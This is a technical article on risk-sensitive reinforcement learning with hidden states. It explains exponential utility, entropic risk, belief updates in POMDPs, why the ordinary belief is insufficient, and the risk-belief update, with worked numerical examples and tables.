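# Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning with hidden states: exponential utility and belief-state methods

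## Exponential utility and hidden Markov states

Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning with hidden states is the study of agents that see only noisy signals of the state of the system they control, and that care about the spread of their total cost as well as its average. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions over time. When the agent has a model of the system from the start, the same problems belong to planning and stochastic control, which are the source of most of the theory.

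The standard way to handle hidden states is to track a belief, a probability distribution over the states the system might be in. The standard way to handle risk is to use exponential utility, which ranks policies by the average of an exponential of the total cost. Used alone, each method leads to a Bellman equation, which defines the best value now in terms of the best values one step later.

### A Markov chain behind noisy observations

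*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) starts with the example of a robot navigating an office building. Its movements sometimes fail, and its sensors sometimes mistake a corridor for a corner. The robot may be nearly certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, but unable to tell which floor.

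The usual model for such a problem is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A finite POMDP has a finite set $S$ of states, a finite set $A$ of actions and a finite set $\Omega$ of observations. The entry $T(s,a,s')$ of the transition matrix $T$ is the probability that action $a$ takes the system from state $s$ to state $s'$. The entry $O(s',a,o)$ of the observation matrix $O$ is the probability that the agent observes $o$ after action $a$ brings the system to $s'$. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ has cost $c(s,a)$, and the initial state has distribution $b_0$.

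At step $t$ the system is in some state $s_t$, the agent picks $a_t$, the cost $c(s_t,a_t)$ accrues, the system moves to $s_{t+1}$, and the agent receives $o_{t+1}$. After $N$ steps the total cost is

$$C=\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} c(s_t,a_t).$$

The next state depends on the past only through the current state and action (the Markov property). The agent does not observe the cost as it accrues. If it did, the cost would provide information about the state and would belong in the observation.

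Other versions of the model differ in small ways. In *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026), the observation depends only on the state. *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Bäuerle and Rieder, 2015) splits the state into a visible part and a hidden part that move jointly, which also covers the case where the hidden part is an unknown constant.

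### The ordinary belief

At step $t$, the agent knows only its history, $h_t=(b_0,a_0,o_1,\dots,a_{t-1},o_t)$. A policy could assign an action to every possible history, but the number of histories grows exponentially with $t$. To avoid this growth, the policy can instead use the ordinary belief $b_t(s)$, the posterior probability of state $s$ given $h_t$.

The belief needs no stored history, because Bayes' rule updates it one step at a time. Suppose the agent holds belief $b$, takes action $a$ and observes $o$. It first pushes the belief through the transition matrix, which gives each state $s'$ the predicted probability $\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)$. It then multiplies each prediction by the probability of the observation in that state and rescales so that the results sum to one:

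$$b^{a,o}(s')=\frac{O(s',a,o)\sum_{s}T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{P(o\mid b,a)},$$

$$P(o\mid b,a)=\sum_{s'}O(s',a,o)\sum_{s}T(s,a,s')\,b(s).$$

Kaelbling and her co-authors illustrate this with a corridor of four cells. Cell 3 is the goal, and the other three look identical. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent the opposite way. An agent that runs into a wall stays put. The agent is initially equally likely to be in any of the three non-goal cells, so $b=(1/3,\,1/3,\,0,\,1/3)$. It moves east and does not see the goal. The predicted probabilities are 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3, the observation rules out cell 3, and rescaling gives $(0.1,\,0.45,\,0,\,0.45)$. It moves east again and still does not see the goal, so the belief becomes about $(0.1,\,0.164,\,0,\,0.736)$. The agent is now fairly sure that it is in cell 4 and has been there from the start, since it would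 have passed through the goal if it had come from the west.

For an agent that minimises expected cost, the belief is a sufficient statistic: a summary of the history from which the agent can choose an action as well as from the whole history. The argument is short. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so the expected total cost splits into one term per step, and conditioning each term on the history gives

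$$\mathbb{E}[C]=\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{s}b_t(s)\,c(s,a_t)\Big].$$

Each term depends on the history only through $b_t$ and $a_t$. The next belief depends on the history only through $b_t$, $a_t$ and the new observation, whose probability $P(o\mid b_t,a_t)$ the agent can compute. So the beliefs themselves form a controlled Markov process, one that the agent sees completely, and the best expected cost from step $t$ onward satisfies

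$$J_t(b)=\min_{a}\Big\{\sum_{s}b(s)\,c(s,a)+\sum_{o}P(o\mid b,a)\,J_{t+1}\big(b^{a,o}\big)\Big\},\qquad J_N(b)=0.$$

This recursion also accounts for the value of information, so sensing actions don't require a separate category. An action that only makes the belief more precise, such as reading a sign on the wall, is worth taking whenever it reduces the second term by more than its immediate cost.

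*Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (Åström, 1965) is an early treatment of the problem. In *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, Smallwood and Sondik (1973) proved that the optimal payoff with finitely many steps left is a piecewise-linear, convex function of the state probabilities. With costs in place of payoffs, $J_t$ is the minimum of finitely many linear functions of $b$, hence concave, and the agent tends to expect the highest costs where it is most uncertain. This structure makes exact solutions possible for small problems, but they still take a lot of computation because the beliefs form a continuum even when there are only a few states.

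### Exponential utility and entropic risk

Nothing above distinguishes a policy that always costs 50 from one that usually costs nothing and occasionally costs 1000. Exponential utility does. The agent minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\gamma C}\big]$$

for some risk parameter $\gamma>0$. Because the exponential grows faster than any straight line, large totals weigh more than in proportion to their size. The value of $\mathbb{E}[e^{\gamma C}]$ has no natural unit, so it is usual to convert it back to the scale of costs by inverting the exponential. The result is the entropic risk,

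$$\rho_\gamma(C)=\frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\gamma C}\big].$$

Economists call $\rho_\gamma(C)$ a certainty equivalent, meaning the sure cost that the agent finds as bad as the random cost $C$. For $\gamma>0$, taking the logarithm and dividing by $\gamma$ preserve order, so a policy that minimises $\mathbb{E}[e^{\gamma C}]$ also minimises $\rho_\gamma(C)$.

A Taylor expansion connects entropic risk with the variance. For small $\gamma$,

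$$\mathbb{E}[e^{\gamma C}]=1+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[C]+\tfrac{\gamma^2}{2}\mathbb{E}[C^2]+\dots,$$

and applying $\ln(1+x)=x-x^2/2+\dots$ and dividing by $\gamma$ leaves

$$\rho_\gamma(C)=\mathbb{E}[C]+\frac{\gamma}{2}\operatorname{Var}(C)+O(\gamma^2).$$

For a Gaussian cost, the first two terms give the exact value, as Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*. For other distributions, the later terms also matter, and they depend on skewness and higher-order cumulants.

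*Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) compares a 5% chance of winning 1000 with a sure 50, and remarks that most people take the sure 50. If the lottery is over costs instead, the agent pays 1000 with probability 0.05 and nothing otherwise, so the mean cost is 50 and the variance is 47,500. At $\gamma=0.001$ the expected exponential is $0.95+0.05\,e^{1}\approx1.0859$. Its logarithm is about 0.0824, and dividing by $\gamma$ gives an entropic risk of 82.4. An agent with this risk parameter would therefore pay 80 for full insurance against a loss that averages 50. The next table repeats the calculation for other values of $\gamma$.

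| γ | Entropic risk | Mean + (γ/2) × variance |
|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 5.1 | −187.5 |
| −0.001 | 32.1 | 26.3 |
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.0001 | 52.4 | 52.4 |
| 0.001 | 82.4 | 73.8 |
| 0.01 | 700.5 | 287.5 |
| 0.1 | 970.0 | 2,425 |

The approximation is excellent at $\gamma = 0.0001$, about a tenth too low at $0.001$, and useless at $0.1$, where it exceeds the worst possible outcome. Whether $\gamma$ is small depends on its product with the range of the total cost, and therefore on the unit of cost. An agent that switches from euros to cents must divide $\gamma$ by 100 to keep the same preferences.

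Guth and Kunisch (2025), in *Approximation of risk-averse optimal feedback control*, recall that entropic risk increases with its parameter, strictly so unless the cost is constant. The table also shows the limits. Entropic risk tends to the mean as $\gamma\to0$, to the worst cost that has positive probability (here 1000) as $\gamma\to+\infty$, and to the best (here 0) as $\gamma\to-\infty$. If the worst cost has probability $p$, the entropic risk falls short of it by at most $\ln(1/p)/\gamma$, so for large $\gamma$ the risk depends on the size of the worst cost and hardly at all on its probability.

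The weights $e^{\gamma C}/\mathbb{E}[e^{\gamma C}]$, which appear in the gradient formula that Guth and Kunisch derive for their control problem, act like a change of probabilities. In the lottery, the costly outcome has probability 5%, but its weighted probability is 12.5% at $\gamma=0.001$ and 99.9% at $\gamma=0.01$.

From here on, the agent minimises costs, and $\gamma$ above 0 means risk aversion. Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search*, use the same convention, but much of the literature maximises rewards. A result for rewards translates through $r=-c$ and a change of sign in the parameter. With total reward $R=-C$ and $\beta=-\gamma$,

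$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big]=-\rho_\gamma(C),$$

so maximising the left side is the same as minimising entropic risk, and a risk-averse agent has $\beta<0$. Marthe and colleagues write it this way. A further trap is that some authors put the minus sign into the exponent: *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has rewards with $e^{-\beta R}$, and there a positive $\beta$ is risk-averse after all.

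### The Bellman equation when the state is visible

Suppose for the moment that the agent sees the state. Its problem is then an ordinary Markov decision process, and the difficulty is that $e^{\gamma C}$ does not split into a sum over steps, so the argument behind the recursion for $J_t$ is no longer available. It splits into a product instead. Write $K_t=\sum_{k<t}c(s_k,a_k)$ for the cost already incurred at step $t$. Given the states and actions so far,

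$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\gamma C}\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,s_t\big]=e^{\gamma K_t}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[e^{\gamma\sum_{k\ge t}c(s_k,a_k)}\,\Big|\,s_0,a_0,\dots,s_t\Big].$$

An agent that has seen every state up to now can work out $K_t$ exactly. The factor $e^{\gamma K_t}$ is then a known positive number that multiplies the value of every available action alike, and it cannot change which action is best. By the Markov property, the best achievable value of the second factor depends only on $s_t$. Call this value $W_t(s)$. Separating off the cost of the current step gives

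$$W_t(s)=\min_{a}\;e^{\gamma c(s,a)}\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,W_{t+1}(s'),\qquad W_N(s)=1.$$

This is the multiplicative Bellman equation. The agent works backwards from the last step, as in the expected-cost case, but multiplies by an exponential of the current cost instead of adding the cost. The lecture notes *Risk Sensitive MDPs* (2024) include this factor in the transition matrix by defining $D(s,a,s')=e^{\gamma c(s,a)}\,T(s,a,s')$. The recursion then looks like a standard one, except that the rows of $D$ no longer sum to one.

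Taking logarithms returns the recursion to units of cost. With $V_t=\frac1\gamma\ln W_t$,

$$V_t(s)=\min_{a}\Big\{c(s,a)+\frac1\gamma\ln\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,e^{\gamma V_{t+1}(s')}\Big\},\qquad V_N(s)=0.$$

The second term is the entropic risk of the next state's value, and it becomes the ordinary expectation as $\gamma\to0$. For $\gamma<0$, the logarithmic form is unchanged, but the minimum in the multiplicative form becomes a maximum because dividing by a negative $\gamma$ reverses the order. Fei, Yang and colleagues (2021) make the corresponding switch for rewards in *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*.

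The two forms are mathematically equivalent but behave differently in numerical computation. In the lottery with $\gamma=0.1$, the costly outcome contributes a term of order $e^{100}$, roughly $10^{43}$, so an estimate from samples depends almost entirely on whether the samples include that outcome. In *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, Granados and Pacheco attribute the high variance and numerical instability of existing policy-gradient methods to the updates that this objective requires.

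The exponential has the special property that past cost drops out of the decision. In the earlier lottery, an agent with $\gamma=0.001$ buys insurance offered at 80, since 80 is less than 82.4, whether it has already lost nothing or 1000. By contrast, the decision does depend on past losses for an agent that minimises $\mathbb{E}[C^2]$, which is also a risk-averse objective for non-negative costs. With no earlier losses, it compares $80^2=6{,}400$ with $0.05\times1000^2=50{,}000$ and insures. With 1000 already lost, it compares $1080^2=1{,}166{,}400$ with $0.95\times1000^2+0.05\times2000^2=1{,}150{,}000$ and declines. It therefore has to keep track of its running total even when it sees every state. Economists call the exponential's property constant absolute risk aversion. For a utility $U$, the ratio $U''/U'$ measures aversion to costs, and for $U(C)=e^{\gamma C}$ it equals $\gamma$ at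 every level of cost. Marthe and colleagues cite proofs that entropic risk is the only nonlinear criterion of the total with a recursion of this kind.

Howard and Matheson (1972) introduced the approach in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, which gave the field its name. They worked with rewards and a constant risk sensitivity. For processes of finite duration they used value iteration (the backward recursion above), and for infinite duration, where questions of averaging and discounting arise, they developed a policy-iteration method. Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, solved the problem for linear systems whose cost is the exponential of a quadratic form. The optimal controller is linear, as it is for expected cost, but it depends on the noise covariance. Jacobson also showed that it coincides with the solution of a deterministic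 differential game.

Factoring out $e^{\gamma K_t}$ and the dependence on $s_t$ alone both require the agent to observe the state. Bäuerle and Rieder point out that in a POMDP the cost incurred so far is unobservable, because costs depend on hidden states. The factor $e^{\gamma K_t}$ therefore has to stay inside the expectation.

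## Why the ordinary belief is not enough

An agent that minimises expected cost in a POMDP can ignore the cost it has already incurred, even though it does not know that cost. Expectations add, so the expected past cost is the same whatever the agent does next. Laschos, Seidel and Obermayer (2019), in *Multivariate Utility Optimization*, attribute the sufficiency of the belief to this linearity of expectation.

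Under exponential utility, the past multiplies the future instead. Write $F_t=\sum_{k\ge t}c(s_k,a_k)$ for the cost still to come, so that $C=K_t+F_t$. By the Markov property, past and future costs are independent given the history and the present state. Splitting the expectation by the present state therefore gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\gamma C}\mid h_t\big]=\sum_s b_t(s)\,m_t(s)\,G_t(s),$$

$$m_t(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\gamma K_t}\mid h_t,s_t=s\big],\qquad G_t(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\gamma F_t}\mid h_t,s_t=s\big].$$

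Only $G_t$ depends on what the agent does from step $t$ onward. If the state is visible, the sum has a single term and the factor $m_t$ cancels, as before. If the state is hidden, the agent should minimise $\sum_s b_t(s)\,m_t(s)\,G_t(s)$, but the ordinary belief supplies only $b_t$, which is enough to minimise $\sum_s b_t(s)\,G_t(s)$. The two problems have the same solution when $m_t(s)$ is the same for all states with positive probability. The solutions can differ when the accumulated cost would have been higher on the way to some states than to others.

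So the agent doesn't need to know its past cost if that cost is unrelated to the present state. Fernández-Gaucherand and Marcus (1994), in *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Control of Hidden Markov Models*, call an action resetting if it leads to one particular state from every state. Just after such an action, the agent knows its state even if it doesn't know its past cost, so the sum again has one term and the ordinary belief is enough.

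### Two histories with the same belief

A small example proves that the ordinary belief is not enough. The hidden state is good or bad, with probability 1/2 each, and never changes. The observations carry no information about it, so the ordinary belief is $(1/2,\,1/2)$ throughout. The first action either costs 0 in both states, or costs 0 in the good state and 2 in the bad one. The agent then chooses between "safe", which costs 1, and "gamble", which costs 0 in the good state and 1.4 in the bad one. The risk parameter is $\gamma=1$.

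After the free first action, safe gives $e^{1}\approx2.72$ and gamble gives $(1+e^{1.4})/2\approx2.53$, so the agent should gamble. After the costly one, safe gives $(e^{1}+e^{3})/2\approx11.40$ and gamble gives $(1+e^{3.4})/2\approx15.48$, so it should play safe.

| First action | Second action | Total if good | Total if bad | Expected exponential | Entropic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Safe | 1 | 1 | 2.72 | 1.00 |
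| Free | Gamble | 0 | 1.4 | 2.53 | 0.93 |
| Costs 2 if bad | Safe | 1 | 3 | 11.40 | 2.43 |
| Costs 2 if bad | Gamble | 0 | 3.4 | 15.48 | 2.74 |

The belief, the available actions and the future costs are the same after both histories, but the best action differs, so no Bellman equation on the ordinary belief can give the best action for both.

The variance explains the switch. The gamble costs 0.7 on average, 0.3 less than playing safe, so a risk-neutral agent takes it after either history. After the free action, the gamble adds a variance of only 0.49, which is small enough for the risk-sensitive agent to accept in return for the lower average cost. After the costly action, the agent already stands to lose 2 if the state is bad, and the gamble loses in that same state. Gambling therefore raises the variance of the total cost from 1 to $1+0.49+2\times0.7=2.89$, where 0.7 is the covariance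 between the two costs.

A possible past loss doesn't always call for more caution. If the first action had caused a loss of 2 in the good state and none in the bad one, the gamble would work as a hedge. The total loss would be 2 or 1.4, with an expected exponential of 5.72, against 11.40 for the safe action. The agent therefore needs to remember which states the losses belong to, which it can't recover from their total size.

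The effect holds for a range of costs and values of $\gamma$. With $\gamma=1$, the agent should switch to safe whenever the first action's cost in the bad state is more than about 0.25. With the original costs, the two histories call for different actions for every $\gamma$ between roughly 0.34 and 1.41. Below that range the agent is close enough to risk-neutral to gamble after both histories, and above it the agent plays safe after both.

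If the agent chose its own first action, it could always take the free one, and the second history would never happen. A fair coin therefore decides the first action. The agent sees the result, which has no further effect. (Formally, the result is a component of the state that disappears before the second choice.) A policy based on the ordinary belief has to treat both histories alike. Its expected exponential is 7.06 if it always plays safe and 9.00 if it always gambles, while an agent that remembers the coin gets 6.96. Remembering the coin improves on always playing safe by only about 0.014 in entropic risk, but a policy based on the ordinary belief cannot achieve this improvement.

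There is also a simple limit on the damage. Suppose an agent forgets all costs before step $t$ and then follows the policy that minimises $\sum_s b_t(s)\,G_t(s)$. Replacing $m_t(s)$ by its largest value on one side and its smallest on the other shows that the agent's entropic risk exceeds the optimum by at most

$$\frac1\gamma\ln\frac{\max_s m_t(s)}{\min_s m_t(s)},$$

where $s$ ranges over the states with positive probability. This is the gap between the entropic risks of the past cost given the most and the least expensive present state. After the costly first action the bound is 2, and the actual loss from gambling is 0.31. An agent whose hidden states have all cost nearly the same so far can therefore use the ordinary belief with little loss.

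### Averaging costs under the belief

A second mistake looks even more natural. In the Bellman equation for expected cost, the belief takes the place of the state, and the cost of a step is the average

$$\bar c(b,a)=\sum_s b(s)\,c(s,a).$$

A risk-sensitive method run on this belief process can account only for the randomness of future beliefs, because $\bar c$ has already averaged out the uncertainty about the current state.

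Take a hidden cost of plus or minus 1 with equal odds. Its average under the belief is 0, and a method that sees only the average treats the action as free. Its entropic risk at $\gamma=1$ is

$$\ln\frac{e^{1}+e^{-1}}{2}=\ln\cosh 1\approx0.43.$$

By Jensen's inequality, averaging can only understate the risk of a single step when $\gamma>0$. Replacing the average with the entropic risk of the immediate cost under the belief, $\frac1\gamma\ln\sum_s b(s)\,e^{\gamma c(s,a)}$, gives the right answer for one step but not for several. Suppose the agent incurs the hidden cost of plus or minus 1 ten times without learning anything about its sign. The total is plus or minus 10 if the sign stays fixed for all ten steps, but gains and losses partly cancel if the sign is drawn afresh each time.

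| Calculation at γ = 1 | Sign fixed for ten steps | Sign redrawn at each step |
|---|---|---|
| True entropic risk of the total | 9.31 | 4.34 |
| Sum of averaged costs | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of each step's entropic risk under the belief | 4.34 | 4.34 |

The belief is $(1/2,\,1/2)$ before every payment in both cases, so any method that scores each step by its current belief must give both the same total. The cases differ in the correlation between steps, which such a method ignores. The two-history example shows the same problem. The repaired method values safe at 1 and gamble at 0.93 whatever happened before, so it gambles after the costly first action too.

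Over several steps, averaging costs over the belief can also overstate the risk. Suppose a hidden sign is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first step's cost equals the sign, an observation then reveals the sign, and the second step's cost is its opposite, so the true total is always 0. The averaged cost is 0 for the first step, because the sign is still unknown, and then plus or minus 1 for the second. The averaged total therefore has an entropic risk of 0.43 although the true risk is 0, and an agent using it would accept a higher expected cost to avoid a loss that cannot occur.

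Averaged costs are common in current work on risk-averse planning, though mostly with measures of risk other than exponential utility. *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. It defines the immediate cost as the average under the belief and applies CVaR to the value of the next belief. If the observations never reveal the sign, the next belief is known in advance, and the hidden plus or minus 1 has value 0 at every level of risk aversion. Pariente and Indelman also use averaged costs in their work on accelerated policy evaluation.

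Pariente and Indelman (2026) later identified the gap themselves, writing in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* that in existing methods of this kind "the risk within the belief is left unaddressed". To address it, they apply CVaR to the immediate cost under the belief and then minimise the expected sum of these risk-adjusted costs. This is practical because any planner built for expected cost can handle the new problem once its cost function is changed. With $\alpha=1/2$, the hidden plus or minus 1 now counts as 1, and ten payments count as 10. That equals the CVaR of the total if the sign is fixed, but if the sign is redrawn at each step, the CVaR of the total is only about 2.5.

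This doesn't make their methods wrong, because they were designed to limit other quantities: the danger of ending up with a bad belief and the danger of being in a bad state at a given moment. The error arises when someone uses averaged costs to compute the risk of the total cost the agent actually incurs.

### Shiryaev's result and a paper that overlooked it

The posterior first proved insufficient in a problem with only one decision, when to raise an alarm. The distribution of a data stream changes at an unknown time $\theta$, and an observer wants to raise the alarm at a time $\tau$ soon after $\theta$ but not before. If the penalty is proportional to the delay, the observer needs only the posterior probability $\pi_t$ that the change has happened.

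Širyaev (1964; more often spelled Shiryaev), in *On Markov Sufficient Statistics in Nonadditive Bayes Problems of Sequential Analysis*, studied criteria that do not add up over time in this way. For non-additive criteria of a special form and data from an exponential family, a broad class of distributions that includes the Gaussian, he found a finite number of sufficient statistics that together form a Markov process. Gapeev and Shiryaev (2010), in *Bayesian quickest detection problems for some diffusion processes*, later explained that the components of this process differ from the posterior probability. For a penalty proportional to the delay raised to a power $\delta$, the observer needs to remember only a finite list of numbers if $\delta$ is a whole number, but the sufficient statistic is infinite-dimensional if it is not.

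The exponential penalty is the closest relative of exponential utility. Here the observer minimises

$$P(\tau<\theta)+c\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\gamma(\tau-\theta)^+}-1\big],$$

where $(\tau-\theta)^+$ is the delay, or zero if the alarm comes too early. Poor had studied this problem in discrete time, and Beibel (2000), in *A Note on Sequential Detection with Exponential Penalty for the Delay*, solved it in continuous time for Brownian motion that acquires a drift at time $\theta$. With a linear penalty, the best rule raises the alarm when the posterior odds $\pi_t/(1-\pi_t)$ reach a threshold. With the exponential penalty, it does so when the following quantity reaches a threshold:

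$$\frac{1}{1-\pi_t}\int_0^t e^{\gamma(t-s)}\,P(\theta\in ds\mid\text{data up to }t).$$

These are the posterior odds, except that each possible change time $s$ is weighted by the exponential of the delay since $s$ as well as by its probability. As $\gamma$ tends to 0, they reduce to the ordinary posterior odds.

This problem has the same structure as the two-history example. The hidden state is whether the change has happened, and the past cost is the delay so far, which is zero if it hasn't and positive but unknown if it has. Suppose two observers both put the probability of a change at 1/2. If the change has happened, it happened one day ago for the first observer and ten days ago for the second. Both have ordinary odds of 1, but with $\gamma=0.1$ per day, their weighted odds are about 1.11 and 2.72. Waiting another day adds the same expected penalty for both observers if the penalty is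 linear. If it is exponential, waiting adds about two and a half times as much for the second observer, who therefore has more reason to raise the alarm now.

Fernández-Gaucherand and Marcus credit Shiryaev with showing that the posterior suffices for the expected value of additive costs but not for non-additive criteria. They apply the second result to hidden Markov models with an exponential of summed costs, and remark that A. Gheorghe overlooked it in *Partially Observable Markov Processes with a Risk-sensitive Decision Maker* (*Revue Roumaine de Mathématiques Pures et Appliquées*, 1977). They do not say where Gheorghe's argument fails. Shiryaev studied a stopping problem with no control over the hidden process, but the two-history example shows directly that the posterior is not enough for risk-sensitive POMDPs.

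Fernández-Gaucherand and Marcus also attribute the small number of results on risk-sensitive hidden Markov models before the 1990s to the lack of a suitable replacement for the ordinary belief. James, Baras and Elliott had only recently supplied one, the risk belief, which includes the factor $m_t(s)$ as well as the probabilities. Anyone who starts from standard POMDP theory can still go wrong here. Zhang, Chen and Huang (2024), in *Provably Efficient Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight Observation*, warn that a naive adaptation of the usual value functions does not capture the nonlinear structure of the entropic-risk problem.

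### When the agent sees its costs

The ordinary belief does suffice for exponential utility if the agent always knows what it has paid. Suppose that after each action $a$ the agent sees the cost $k=c(s,a)$ as well as the observation $o$. Its history now includes the costs, so its belief must take account of them too. Bayes' rule gives

$$b^{a,k,o}(s')=\frac{O(s',a,o)\sum_{s:\,c(s,a)=k}T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{P(k,o\mid b,a)},$$

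where the denominator is the sum of the numerator over all $s'$. The only change from the earlier update is that the inner sum leaves out states that would have produced a different cost. The result is still an ordinary belief, with no exponential weights.

Define $W_N(b)=1$ and, for $\gamma>0$,

$$W_t(b)=\min_a\sum_{k,o}P(k,o\mid b,a)\,e^{\gamma k}\,W_{t+1}\big(b^{a,k,o}\big).$$

The claim is that the smallest achievable value of $\mathbb{E}[e^{\gamma C}\mid h_t]$ is $e^{\gamma K_t}W_t(b_t)$ for every history. The proof goes backwards from the last step. At step $N$ the agent knows the full cost $K_N=C$, so the conditional expectation is simply $e^{\gamma K_N}$. Now suppose the claim holds at step $t+1$. If the agent takes action $a$ at step $t$ and acts optimally afterwards, the expected exponential is

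$$\sum_{k,o}P(k,o\mid b_t,a)\,e^{\gamma(K_t+k)}\,W_{t+1}\big(b_t^{a,k,o}\big).$$

The agent knows $K_t$, so $e^{\gamma K_t}$ is a common positive factor and can be taken out of the sum. Minimising what remains over $a$ gives $W_t(b_t)$, which proves the claim. An optimal action therefore depends on the history only through $b_t$.

The other form of the exception, in which the cost depends only on the action and on features of the state that the agent can see, is a special case. The agent can work out $k$ before it acts, so it learns nothing new from seeing the cost. The sum over $k$ then has one term, and the belief update reduces to the usual one. Bäuerle and Rieder prove this version in a more general model, where they track the joint distribution of the hidden state and the accumulated cost. They show that it factors into the ordinary posterior for the state and a point mass at the known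 total.

In the two-history example, observing the costs changes the agent's best choice in the second history, because a first cost of 0 reveals the good state and a first cost of 2 reveals the bad one. The agent then gambles in the good state, for a total of 0, and plays safe in the bad state, for a total of 3. The expected exponential is $(1+e^{3})/2\approx10.54$, compared with 11.40 for the best choice without seeing the cost. In the first history, the first action costs 0 in either state, so observing the cost leaves the belief at $(1/2,\,1/2)$ and the agent gambles as before.

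This exception would seem to apply to most reinforcement-learning agents, since they usually receive a reward at every step. *Beyond Expectation* (2026) uses this set-up for exponential utility with visible states. If the state were hidden but the agent still received its rewards, it could add them up. The argument above would then apply with $k=-r$, and an ordinary belief would be enough. This would be true even if the rewards were random given the state and action, as long as the agent saw the actual amounts on which its utility depends.

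However, this requires two conditions. First, the agent must update its belief on the rewards as well as the observations. In the example, an agent that sees a cost of 2 but updates only on the uninformative observations will still hold the belief $(1/2,\,1/2)$. If it then cancels the known factor $e^{2}$ and chooses by this belief, it gambles in the bad state and ends up with 15.48 again, which is worse than the result for an agent that never saw the cost but weighed its past correctly. Second, the agent must see the amounts exactly and in time. If its reading of the cost is noisy, or it learns only the total at the end of the episode, the past factor remains uncertain and can still depend on the hidden state.

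The exception does not apply to some problems. In the house-selling example of Bäuerle and Rieder, a seller receives successive offers from a distribution with an unknown parameter. Each rejection has an unobserved cost that depends on the same parameter. After several rounds, the seller's accumulated cost is therefore correlated with the quality of future offers. If the cost of waiting were fixed and known, the seller could use the ordinary posterior for exponential utility.

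In other cases the modeller chooses whether the agent observes its reward or cost. Zhang and colleagues let the reward depend on the hidden state, but their agent's policy uses only the history of actions and observations. The agent therefore can't cancel its past reward and needs a different statistic. Laschos and his co-authors describe a common workaround, which is to assume that the agent sees the running cost or the part of the process that determines it. Hou, Yeoh and Varakantham (2016), in *Solving Risk-Sensitive POMDPs With and Without Cost Observations*, treat the two cases as separate problems for agents that aim to keep their total cost below a threshold. With a threshold, unlike with exponential utility, seeing the costs does not make the belief sufficient by itself, because the agent must also remember how much cost it has accumulated.

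## The risk belief and its Bellman equation

An agent that cannot see its costs has to minimise $\sum_s b_t(s)\,m_t(s)\,G_t(s)$, but the ordinary belief supplies only $b_t$. The agent can instead track the product $b_t(s)\,m_t(s)$, which also needs just one number per hidden state and has a one-step update almost identical in form to Bayes' rule.

### Definition and update

Fix a history with actions $a_0,\dots,a_{t-1}$ and observations $o_1,\dots,o_t$. Many paths of hidden states could lie behind it. Take each path that ends in state $s$, multiply its joint probability with the observations by the exponential of the cost along it, and add up the results:

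$$\sigma_t(s)=\sum_{s_0,\dots,s_{t-1}} b_0(s_0)\prod_{k=0}^{t-1}e^{\gamma c(s_k,a_k)}\,T(s_k,a_k,s_{k+1})\,O(s_{k+1},a_k,o_{k+1}),\qquad s_t=s.$$

The vector $\sigma_t$ is the risk belief, a term that Zhang and colleagues use. Control theorists call it the information state. No cost has accrued at the start, so $\sigma_0=b_0$.

Let $\ell_t$ be the probability of the observations $o_1,\dots,o_t$ under the actions taken. Conditioning on the history and the present state then gives

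$$\sigma_t(s)=\ell_t\,b_t(s)\,m_t(s).$$

Since $\ell_t$ is the same for every state, $\sigma_t$ contains the product that the agent needs, in the right proportions.

For the update, split off the last step of every path. A path that ends in $s'$ at step $t+1$ was in some state $s$ at step $t$, and everything before that is already in $\sigma_t(s)$. If the agent takes action $a$ and observes $o$, its new risk belief is therefore

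$$\sigma'(s')=O(s',a,o)\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,e^{\gamma c(s,a)}\,\sigma(s).$$

The agent multiplies each entry by the exponential of the cost it would just have paid in that state, pushes the result through the transition matrix, and multiplies by the probability of the observation. Bayes' rule has the same steps without the exponential, and it rescales at the end. The update is linear in $\sigma$, so a matrix $U_{a,o}$ with entries

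$$(U_{a,o})_{s',s}=O(s',a,o)\,T(s,a,s')\,e^{\gamma c(s,a)}$$

performs it, and $\sigma'=U_{a,o}\,\sigma$.

The corridor from the first section illustrates the update. Suppose that a step costs 1 if the agent starts it in cell 4 and 0 otherwise, and that $\gamma=1$. As before, the agent moves east twice and does not see the goal.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 (goal) | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
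| Start: ordinary and risk belief | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| One move: ordinary belief | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| One move: risk belief | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.815 |
| One move: risk belief, rescaled to sum to 1 | 0.056 | 0.254 | 0 | 0.690 |
| Two moves: ordinary belief | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |
| Two moves: risk belief | 0.037 | 0.060 | 0 | 1.995 |
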